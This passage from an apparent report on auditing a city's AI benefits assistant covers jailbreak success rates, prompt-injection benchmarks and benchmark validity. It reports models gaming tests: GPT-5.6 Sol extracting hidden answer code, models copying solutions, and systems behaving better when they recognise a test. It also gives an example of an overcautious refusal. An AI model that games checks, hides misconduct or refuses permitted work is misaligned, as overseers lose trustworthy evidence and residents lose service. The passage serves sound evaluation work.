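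The number of tries can make the largest difference to the measured success rate. The formula for repeated extraction attempts applies here too, so a 1% chance of success per try becomes 63% over 100 independent tries. As with repeated tasks, an average can hide differences between goals. If attacks on one goal in 100 always succeed and attacks on the other 99 never do, the average is also 1% per try, but 100 tries at each goal achieve only 1% of the goals. An average of 1% per try can therefore mean that an attacker who simply repeats the attack 100 times per goal achieves anywhere from 1% to 63% of the goals. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

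Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 0.89 and an established one scored 0.31. The new method had 392 tries at each goal and the established one had a single try. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

They also tested whether simply repeating a request could get a forbidden reply. They sent 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each and got a forbidden reply at least once for 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods on the same model, the best scored 88% and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new method adds little if it can't beat plain repetition.

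### Effort, goals and judges

One person testing a model for a day through an ordinary account will usually find less than experts who have months and access to the model's internals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. This shows that many attacks exist, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

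Easy or harmless requests raise the attack success rate without showing any danger. In the earlier study of 17 methods, the supposedly forbidden requests included one to explain how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two.

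A judge may be a person, a simple rule or a language model, and its mistakes can create a difference between two equally vulnerable systems. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge recognises × α) + (share of failures the judge counts as successes × (1 − α)).

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each system correctly. For system A, it recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For system B, it recognises 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones, so the measured rate is 60%. B therefore looks considerably less safe than A, even though the true success rate and the judge's accuracy are the same for both.

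Such errors occur in practice. Rando and colleagues say that some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. They also warn that if a defence filters replies in much the same way as the judge does, it can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the harmful replies that the judge misses.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only rates with the same meaning, check that the goals would violate the rules, and report the judge's accuracy for each system and attack method. The city's auditor can follow this advice in one finding: "Two testers with ordinary accounts had two days and up to 50 tries at each of 40 goals. They reached 3 goals on the first try and 9 within 50 tries, and two benefits officers confirmed every success." Another auditor could repeat that test, but not if the report gave only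 a rate of 22.5%.

### Prompt injection

The hidden text in the letter that a resident uploaded to the city's assistant was a prompt injection. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests agents against these attacks in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. A program checks what the agent did, for example whether it sent a payment, without relying on a language model to judge the result.

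AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Usefulness without attack is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of security tests in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.
- Attacker success is the share of security tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

All three are necessary. Suppose an auditor uses the same measures for three versions of the city's assistant.

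| Version | Usefulness without attack | Usefulness under attack | Attacker success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 85% | 60% | 24% |
| Version that refuses all uploads | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Version that needs approval to send data | 82% | 74% | 3% |

The second version has the lowest attacker success rate but is nearly useless. The third loses 3 points of ordinary usefulness but performs far better under attack. The table also shows harm that the attacker success rate doesn't measure. In 16% of the tests of the current version, both the attack and the resident's task failed, so hidden instructions can disrupt the service even when they don't achieve the attacker's goal.

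A low attacker success rate applies only to the attacks tested. A supplier can tune its assistant to resist the attacks in a public benchmark without making it resist new ones, so the auditor should add attacks the supplier has not seen and give testers time to adapt them to the assistant's defences.

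## Checking that a score means what it says

The auditor of the city's assistant now has a score for each property. Before relying on a score, the auditor has to make sure that the test measured the intended property, that its answer key was correct, and that the assistant had not already seen the questions. Eight checks cover the most common problems.

| Check | What the auditor does | Sign that something is wrong |
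|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Reads the failures and compares the test with related ones | Many failures have a cause unrelated to the property |
| Faulty items | Has experts rework failed items and a sample of passed ones | Experts disagree with the answer key |
| Leaked items | Compares published questions with new, equally hard ones | The system does clearly better on the published ones |
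| Sampling error | Works out how far chance could move the score | The claimed difference is smaller than that |
| Judge error | Has people mark a sample of the replies that software marked | The software makes more mistakes on one system than on another |
| Test harness | Repeats part of the test with the settings customers get | The score changes a lot |
| Cheating | Reads how the system reached its successes | Some successes exploit a flaw in the test |
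| Recognition of the test | Makes some test cases look like ordinary use | The system behaves better when the test is obvious |

Some of the clearest cases from 2026 concern capability tests, which measure how well a model can do tasks such as writing software or solving puzzles. These tests do not measure any of the four dimensions, but they have the same parts as tests that do: a set of items, a rule for marking the answers, and a test harness (the software, tools, prompts and limits within which a model runs during a test). A fault in any of these parts can spoil a truthfulness or robustness score in the same way.

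### Whether the test measures the property

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned concepts whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52 out of 1. The study also missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

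A test can demand skills that it isn't meant to measure. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems, and its makers present it as a probe of informal reasoning. A model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic correctly, so a wrong answer may not be a failure of reasoning. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a particular format, which some models have trouble producing. Suppose the city's auditor uses a program that accepts only "eligible" or "not eligible". If 20 of the 50 replies it fails correctly say "Yes, you can claim", the test is partly measuring formatting.

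Psychologists use two further checks. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same property give similar results. For example, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that scores on mathematical reasoning benchmarks should converge if they all measure that ability. Discriminant validity means that tests of different properties give distinguishable results. If an honesty test ranks models in almost the same order as a general knowledge test, the honesty test may mostly measure knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. An auditor with a single system can't calculate how test scores correlate across systems, but can look for published results from other systems on the same tests.

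Governments have begun to publish advice on choosing and running tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a January draft on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network advises evaluators to define the property they want to measure before running any tests, read test items by hand, and compare automated marking with people's judgements. It also warns that automated marking can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can mark easily.

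The group's advice does not cover deliberate attacks, agents, the interpretation of results, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It is therefore useful for testing factual answers but offers little on honesty or resistance to attack. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second NIST draft, from August 2026, as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments. This draft may suit the city better, since no public benchmark covers the city's benefit rules.

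### Faulty items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each problem to remove faulty ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a new audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

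OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 problems. But it still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. A gap of a point or two between leading models could therefore have had little to do with programming ability.

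OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher found that 27.4% of the 731 public tasks were broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some of the hidden tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete work could pass. The best pass rate on these tasks was 80.3%, which is higher than the share of sound tasks by either count, so at least 7.7 points of that score, or 14.4 by the engineers' count, came from broken tasks.

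OpenAI's own models are scored on these tests, so the company benefits when people blame the tests for failures. But it also reported lax tests, which make models look better than they are, and this makes its account more credible. Because tests can be lax, the city's auditor should check passes as well as failures. Two benefits officers should rework every question the assistant was marked wrong on, and a sample of those it was marked right on, before seeing the answer key.

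### Leaked items

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. A correct detail that the problem doesn't supply is a strong sign of a leak. In one of the 31, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but the problem didn't state, and the later software version that introduced that option.

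OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. Each model reproduced details of at least some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code. These results show that leaks occurred, but they don't measure how many points the leaks added to the models' scores.

Answers can also leak during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. An auditor therefore has to check whether the system can look up answers during the test, as well as whether it may have learned them beforehand.

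The best defence against a model having already seen the test questions is to write new ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data withheld from them, starting with models that handle both images and text. The city's auditor could write 100 new questions, have benefits officers match them in difficulty to 100 from the city's help page, and compare the scores. If the assistant gets 92% on the help-page questions and 78% on the new ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. That wouldn't necessarily mean cheating, since the supplier may have given the assistant the help page to search. But the 92% would be a poor guide to how well it answers questions the page doesn't cover. Once the auditor has sent the new questions to the supplier's servers, they are no longer secret, so the next audit needs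 a fresh set.

### Sampling error

A score on a limited number of questions is an estimate. Suppose a model gets 60% on a test with 817 questions, the number in TruthfulQA. If the questions are like a random sample of those that matter, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 817) = 0.017.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3.4 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true score anywhere from 56.6% to 63.4%. Halving this margin would take four times as many questions.

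A second model that scored 62% on the same test got about 16 more questions right. This is stronger evidence that it is better if the two models' results differed on few questions. If they differed on only 16, and the second model was right on all of them, it is very probably better. If they differed on 216, with the second model right on 116 and the first on 100, chance could easily explain the gap. The auditor therefore needs the result for each question as well as the totals.

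A test with no failures, such as the 1,000 attempts that produced no leaks, also has a margin of error. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 independent trials would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing no failures. Seeing no failures in 300 trials therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. If the city's assistant has 50,000 conversations a month, a 1% rate would mean 500 failures a month.

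The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor tries 30 situations ten times each, and the assistant always behaves the same way in the same situation, the 300 trials give no more information than 30 would. The true rate could then be almost 10%. In 2026, NIST published a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how much of the variation comes from different sources. NIST illustrated it with results from 22 models on three benchmarks. Such methods are still unusual. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test.

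### Judge error

The mistakes of a language-model judge distort failure rates just as they distort attack success rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work back to the true rate with a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the assistant's failures but also wrongly flags 5% of its good answers. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge flags a share of 0.90θ + 0.05(1 − θ). When it flags 10% of replies,

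θ = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.059.

The true failure rate is about 5.9%, well below the uncorrected figure of 10%. In 1,000 replies, the judge would correctly flag about 53 of the 59 failures, but it would also wrongly flag about 47 good answers.

The correction is only as accurate as the 90% and the 5%, which the auditor estimates by having people mark some of the replies. If those two figures came from 100 failures and 100 good answers, and the 10% from 1,000 replies, the formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% range of 0% to about 10%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 5%, because most replies are good and a small error in that rate affects all the good ones. Marking more good answers would therefore narrow the range much more than marking more failures. If the judge had flagged only 4% of the replies, the correction would give a failure rate below zero, which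 would suggest that the 5% was too high for these replies.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring an LLM judge's mistakes on one system and using them to correct another system's score. Fiedler rates judges by adding the share of correct answers they accept to the share of wrong answers they reject and subtracting 1, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on another's. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both models, the corrected scores ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. An auditor comparing two suppliers therefore needs a separate set of human-marked answers for each.

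### The test harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both are correct, but they come from different harnesses and different settings for how much the model reasons, so the fairest comparison is along each row.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
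|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every developer's model the same plain interface, and the model has to keep any information it will need later in visible notes. The Provider Adapter also uses OpenAI-designed features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra did far better in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

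OpenAI had drawn attention to the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and the oldest messages when the history grew long. The score rose to 38.3% with the two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

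ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter to find out how well a model does with its developer's own tools. Scores from the two are not comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

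The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to mark different models' answers in the same way, but to decide whether the prompts and settings must also match based on the purpose of the test. The city is buying a finished assistant, so the auditor should test it with the supplier's real settings. An auditor comparing two suppliers should test each product as sold, with the same questions and the same marking.

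### Cheating

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

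| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which were among the most informative.

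The same thing could happen in the city. Suppose the assistant can update applications, and the test counts a success whenever an application is marked "processed". An assistant that changes the label without checking the applicant's income would get a perfect score. The auditor should decide before the test what counts as cheating, read a sample of the successes, and publish the number of cheating attempts along with the score under each way of treating them.

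### Systems that recognise a test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. A system that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test. NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, as saying that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the specific test settings.

Recognising a test affects some measurements more than others. An assistant that recognises one might be more careful, but it still won't know a savings limit it didn't know before. Results for honesty, leaks and obedience to hidden instructions depend on which of its possible actions the system chooses, so recognising a test could change them completely.

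An auditor can check whether an assistant behaves differently when it detects a test by running the same cases in two forms. One is obviously artificial, with round numbers and names like "Test User 7", and the other copies the spelling, length and timing of real residents' messages. If the assistant leaks data in none of 300 artificial cases but in 9 of 300 realistic ones, the artificial result is not reliable evidence about ordinary use. Equal results are less informative, because the assistant may have detected that both forms were tests, or that neither was.

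A better score may not mean that a model behaves better, either. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct easy to see, which it found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It added that a future model with much less visible misconduct could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a test before release cannot determine whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

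### How mature the measurements are

Some measurements can pass these checks more easily than others. Five criteria make the differences visible:

- Agreed definition means that researchers use the property's name for the same thing.
- Repeatable procedure means that another team would get a similar result.
- Known error means that the tester can say how far the result could be wrong.
- Link to real outcomes means that a better score goes with less harm or better service.
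- Resistance to gaming means that a supplier can't easily raise the score without improving the property.

The ratings below are judgements, and another auditor might move several of them by one step.

| Measurement | Agreed definition | Repeatable procedure | Known error | Link to real outcomes | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: short factual answers | High: each question has one accepted answer | High: questions and marking categories are fixed | Medium: makers estimate fault rates, but later checks find more | Medium: wrong facts mislead people, but long replies may differ | Low: public questions get into training data |
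| Truthfulness: honesty | Medium: "belief" needs a working definition, and role-play is disputed | Medium: the steps are fixed, but a model interprets the replies | Medium: people have checked the labels on a small sample | Low: the main test uses situations chosen to elicit lies | Low: a model may behave well when it recognises a test |
| Transparency: disclosure | Medium: indicators are explicit, but change between editions | High: two scorers usually agree | Medium: agreement is known, but searches miss documents | Low: a disclosure can be false or reveal bad practice | Medium: outsiders can see what a company published, but filling in the form raises scores |
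| Transparency: insight into outputs | Low: an explanation can be unfaithful in several ways | Low: developers test it differently | Low: nobody can count influences that nobody tried | Medium: explanations can help people predict behaviour | Low: a model can mention every factor whether it mattered or not |
| Security: memorisation | High: testers look for exact text or use a formula | High: the chance of extraction can be calculated | Medium: statistical limits exist, but a better attack may find more | Medium: recovered text is a real leak, but attackers may lack the opening words | Medium: auditors can plant new secrets, but only before training |
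| Security: weight theft | Medium: levels name the attacker to withstand | Low: break-in attempts depend on the testers | Low: a theft may never come to light | Low: a level predicts resistance that nobody can fully test | Medium: companies can prepare for a checklist, but less easily for surprise tests |
| Robustness: bounded image changes | High: researchers share a limit on the change | High: a standard set of attacks needs no adjustment | High: proofs and attacks bound the answer from both sides | Low: real attackers need not respect the limit | High: maintainers run the tests and record better attacks |
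| Robustness: open-ended attacks | Low: the wording has no limit, and definitions of success vary | Low: results depend on testers, tries and judges | Low: nobody knows what untried attacks would achieve | High: a success against the real product is itself the harm | Low: suppliers can tune against known attacks |

A single grade for each dimension would mislead, because robustness contains both the most mature measurement in the table and one of the least mature. Measurement of robustness to bounded image changes rates highly because researchers narrowed the question until they could answer it precisely, but that narrowness is also why it rates low on real outcomes.

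Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) reached a partly similar conclusion in *COMPL-AI Framework*, which matched benchmarks to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and tested 12 models. They judged capability tests comprehensive but called many others, including those for privacy, "simplistic and brittle". They also concluded that tools to test explainability did not yet exist. Memorisation tests have since improved, partly because researchers now calculate how many attempts an extraction would take. Measurements of insight into outputs are still among the weakest, although auditors do have some methods, such as the postcode test.

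A clean result proves less when the test has a low maturity rating, but a single confirmed leak still disproves the supplier's claim.

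## When improving one dimension worsens another

Suppose the supplier trains the city's assistant to ignore hidden instructions in uploaded letters. The attacks now succeed less often, but the assistant gets more benefit questions wrong. The supplier tells the city that this is the price of security. That may be true, but the auditor should check, because two results can move in opposite directions for three different reasons:

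- The goals conflict. No system could fully meet both, so someone has to choose.
- The method is at fault. This way of improving one property harms the other, but another way might not.
- The measurement is at fault. A score fell, although the property it stands for did not.

The auditor can start by testing the same property in another way, since the measurement is usually the easiest thing to check. If the loss is real, the auditor looks for another version or a rival product that does better on one property and no worse on the other. Finding one proves that the supplier could have avoided the loss. If the auditor finds none, perhaps nobody has built one yet, so showing that the goals themselves conflict requires an argument from their definitions.

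### Accuracy and resistance to attack

Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In adversarial training, developers alter pictures to confuse the model as much as possible and teach it to label them correctly. This makes the model harder to attack but usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. They invented a task with two labels. One strong clue points to the correct label 95% of the time. Many weak clues are each barely better than a coin toss, but together they give the correct label more than 99% of the time. An attacker may change every clue slightly, enough to reverse all the weak clues but not the strong one.

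If the strong clue is right with probability *p*, and a classifier errs on a share δ of ordinary cases, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p).

With *p* at 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier that is right 99% of the time therefore cannot exceed 19% accuracy under attack, and one that is right 96% of the time cannot exceed 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without an attack. More training data would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the task itself.

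Real pictures may not be like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes lie in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the two most similar training pictures with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual limit on an attacker's change is 0.031. If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each picture the label of the class with the nearest member would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. Such a change always leaves a picture closer to its own class than to any other.

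An accurate and robust classifier exists in theory, but nobody can build it from a sample because it has to know every picture that belongs to each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against assuming that such a classifier can be learned from data just because it exists. Yang and colleagues also found a fault in the training methods, which produced robust models that did much better on their training pictures than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved accuracy both with and without an attack.

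The two papers are compatible, because Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict in some tasks, while Yang and colleagues found no sign of that conflict in the standard image datasets. Flaws in the training methods better explain any trade-off seen on those datasets. Neither paper establishes whether the two goals conflict in a language model that answers questions about housing benefit.

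### How large the loss is

Developers can choose how to balance a classifier's accuracy against its robustness. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) divide the errors a classifier makes under attack into those it would make anyway and those it makes only when someone alters the picture. Their training method, TRADES, penalises both kinds of error, and the developer decides how much weight each receives.

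A developer's report usually gives a defended model's accuracy with and without an attack, but not the accuracy of a similar undefended model. Bunzel argues that this hides how much the defence lowers accuracy. If a defended model gets 84% of ordinary pictures right, a buyer can't tell whether the defence lowered that figure by 2 points or 10. Bunzel therefore compared 184 of the defended models in RobustBench with undefended models of the same or a related design.

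| Pictures and limit on the attacker's change | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss against a similar undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 steps of 255 per colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, overall change of up to 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8 steps per colour value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
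| ImageNet, up to 4 steps per colour value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

In the first row, the average model gets about 12.5% of pictures wrong without an attack and another 34% wrong only under attack. The losses are approximate because 94 of the 184 comparisons used a related design instead of an exact match. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

Only two defended models beat their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. A hybrid of a robust and an ordinary classifier came within 4.3 points of the best undefended CIFAR-10 model, while the average defended model in that row was 12 points behind. Much of the loss therefore depends on the method. These results are for image models from 2024 or earlier, so the city's supplier can't cite them as the expected loss from defending an assistant.

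### Robustness and privacy

Adversarial training can also make it easier to tell whose data a model learned from. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran membership inference tests on image classifiers with six defences. They reported the test's advantage, which is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%. Compared with undefended models, the advantage was up to 4.5 times as large for face images, 2 times for clothing images and 3.5 times for CIFAR-10. If the advantage rose from 10% to 45%, for example, accuracy would rise from 55% to 72.5%.

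The likely cause is that the defence makes the model give the same answer when a training picture changes slightly, which gives each picture more influence on the model. One defended model labelled 99% of its training pictures correctly but only 87% of new ones, compared with 100% and 95% for an undefended model. Yang and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy to the same kind of gap, so a method that narrows it might reduce both problems.

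These ratios are now mainly of historical interest. They come from small image classifiers and rest on average accuracy, which can hide a few badly exposed people. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) found that earlier membership tests may severely underestimate the risk and that some defences against them work less well than reported. A weak test can therefore hide a conflict or exaggerate one. If the supplier tunes the assistant on residents' letters and adds attacks to the training, the auditor should repeat the membership test with a strong method and examine the results for the most exposed residents.

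### Explanations and privacy

Some explanations disclose training data directly. If the "why?" button shows the three most similar past cases to explain a refusal, and those cases came from real letters, residents will see other people's circumstances.

Other explanations may leak information about the training data indirectly. Suppose the assistant reports how strongly each detail of an application affected its decision. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, so small changes to those records may hardly affect the result. If someone submits Mrs Khan's details and sees unusually weak effects, they have some evidence that her letter was in the training data.

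Both leaks come from how the assistant explains its decisions. It can instead cite the rule it applied and the applicant's own figures, which the applicant already knows. To check for an indirect leak, the auditor can run the membership test twice, once with only the assistant's decisions and once with its explanations as well. If the second test identifies more members, the explanations are leaking information about membership.

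### Privacy and accuracy

Differentially private training usually caps each record's influence on the model at every step and then adds random noise. Both measures can remove useful information.

Differential privacy inherently conflicts with accuracy on rare facts. Suppose only one letter in the training data mentions an exception to the rules, and a model trained without that letter would state the exception correctly 1% of the time. If the privacy guarantee has ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including the letter can raise this to at most 2.7%, because e¹ is about 2.7. A model that reliably learned the exception from that letter would therefore violate the guarantee.

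Common facts don't create this conflict. If thousands of letters mention the savings limit, a model can learn it without depending much on any one of them. Any loss of accuracy on such facts comes from the noise, and more data can reduce that loss. The lower usefulness of Google's VaultGemma shows that the loss had not disappeared by 2025.

The loss of accuracy depends on ε, the amount of data and the task, so a figure for another model is a poor guide. The supplier should train the assistant with and without the guarantee, and the auditor should report accuracy separately for common and rare questions. The city can also avoid part of the conflict by having the assistant look up rare rules in an official document, so that it does not have to learn them from residents' letters.

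### Preference training

Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences. People choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. Developers first train the model to imitate the chosen replies, then reward it for favouring that kind over the rejected kind. They hope this makes the model more helpful and less harmful.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested what else changes when models are trained on human preferences. They trained four open models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They used two standard methods for the reward stage, PPO and DPO. They ran five tests before training, after the imitation stage and after the reward stage.

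| Property | What the test measured | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognising 983 wrongful acts as wrong | Failures fell 31% | Both |
| Toxicity | Offensive continuations of unfinished sentences | No clear change | The stages roughly cancelled out |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | Rose 150% | Imitation |
| Truthfulness | Correct choices on TruthfulQA | Fell 25% | Imitation |
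| Privacy | Revealing details the user had asked it to protect | Rose 12% | Reward |

The ethics result is a relative change, since failures fell from 56.8% of the acts to about 39%. If the truthfulness result is also relative, a 25% fall would take a model from 40% to 30%, not to 15%.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned to agree with users and comply with their latest request. This could explain much of the table, including the improvement. In the ethics test, the model had to say whether an act was against human morality, and every act was wrong, so "yes" was always correct. In the stereotype test, the model had to say whether it agreed with a biased statement, so "yes" was always the bad answer. A model that said "yes" more often would therefore look both more ethical and more prejudiced. To rule this out, testers could include harmless acts in the ethics test and reverse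 the wording of half the questions in each test.

The privacy test is also open to question, because the user who asks for the private detail is the one who supplied it. A model that repeats the detail after being asked to keep it confidential has failed to follow instructions, but that differs from telling a stranger. Preference training seemed to help privacy in another experiment, where Asante and colleagues found that the preference-trained chat versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 revealed much less of their training data than the base versions did. The two studies measured different leaks and used models trained on different data, so neither supports a general claim that preference training harms or helps privacy.

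The study by Li and colleagues is still good evidence that developers can't assume general preference data will improve truthfulness or privacy. It does not show that the goals conflict, because they tested only one general-purpose dataset, and data selected with truthfulness and privacy in mind might have had a different effect. Some developers had already added safety labels or separate rewards for following rules. The models they tested were also small and are now old. Li and colleagues expected larger models to behave similarly but did not test any.

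An auditor can test a model after each training stage, as the researchers did. This let them see that truthfulness fell mainly during imitation and privacy mainly during the reward stage. A supplier with results only from before and after training would not know which stage to change.

### When properties improve together

*TrustLLM* found that trustworthiness and usefulness tend to rise together across models, but changing a single model can still improve one and worsen the other. Suppose three assistants score 70, 80 and 90 for usefulness and 60, 70 and 80 for resistance to attack. The two scores rise together, perhaps because the developer of the best assistant has more money and skill. Extra training against attacks might still raise that assistant's resistance from 80 to 88 while lowering its usefulness from 90 to 86.

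The finding shows that buyers need not expect a useful product to be untrustworthy. It gives less support to a supplier's claim that making the assistant more useful will also make it safer. Huang and colleagues found that changes in one dimension often affect others, and that some models are overly cautious, which makes them less useful. For example, an assistant that refuses to tell a resident her own benefit award is less useful without protecting anyone.

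Properties also differ in whether they pass from one model to another. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with 14 million parameters, then used its answers to train one with 410 million. They gave the small model extra training for robustness or privacy, and in some runs did the same for the large one.

Robustness to changes of style passed well from the small model to the large one. On sentences rewritten in another style, such as Shakespearean English, the small model was right 72% of the time and the large one 75%, although only the small one had received the extra training. The large model resisted attacks better than the small one when neither or both had the extra training, but not when only the small one did. When the small model had 70 million parameters, the large one did no better even when both had the extra training. Extra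 training for attack resistance reduced ordinary accuracy by no more than 1.5%.

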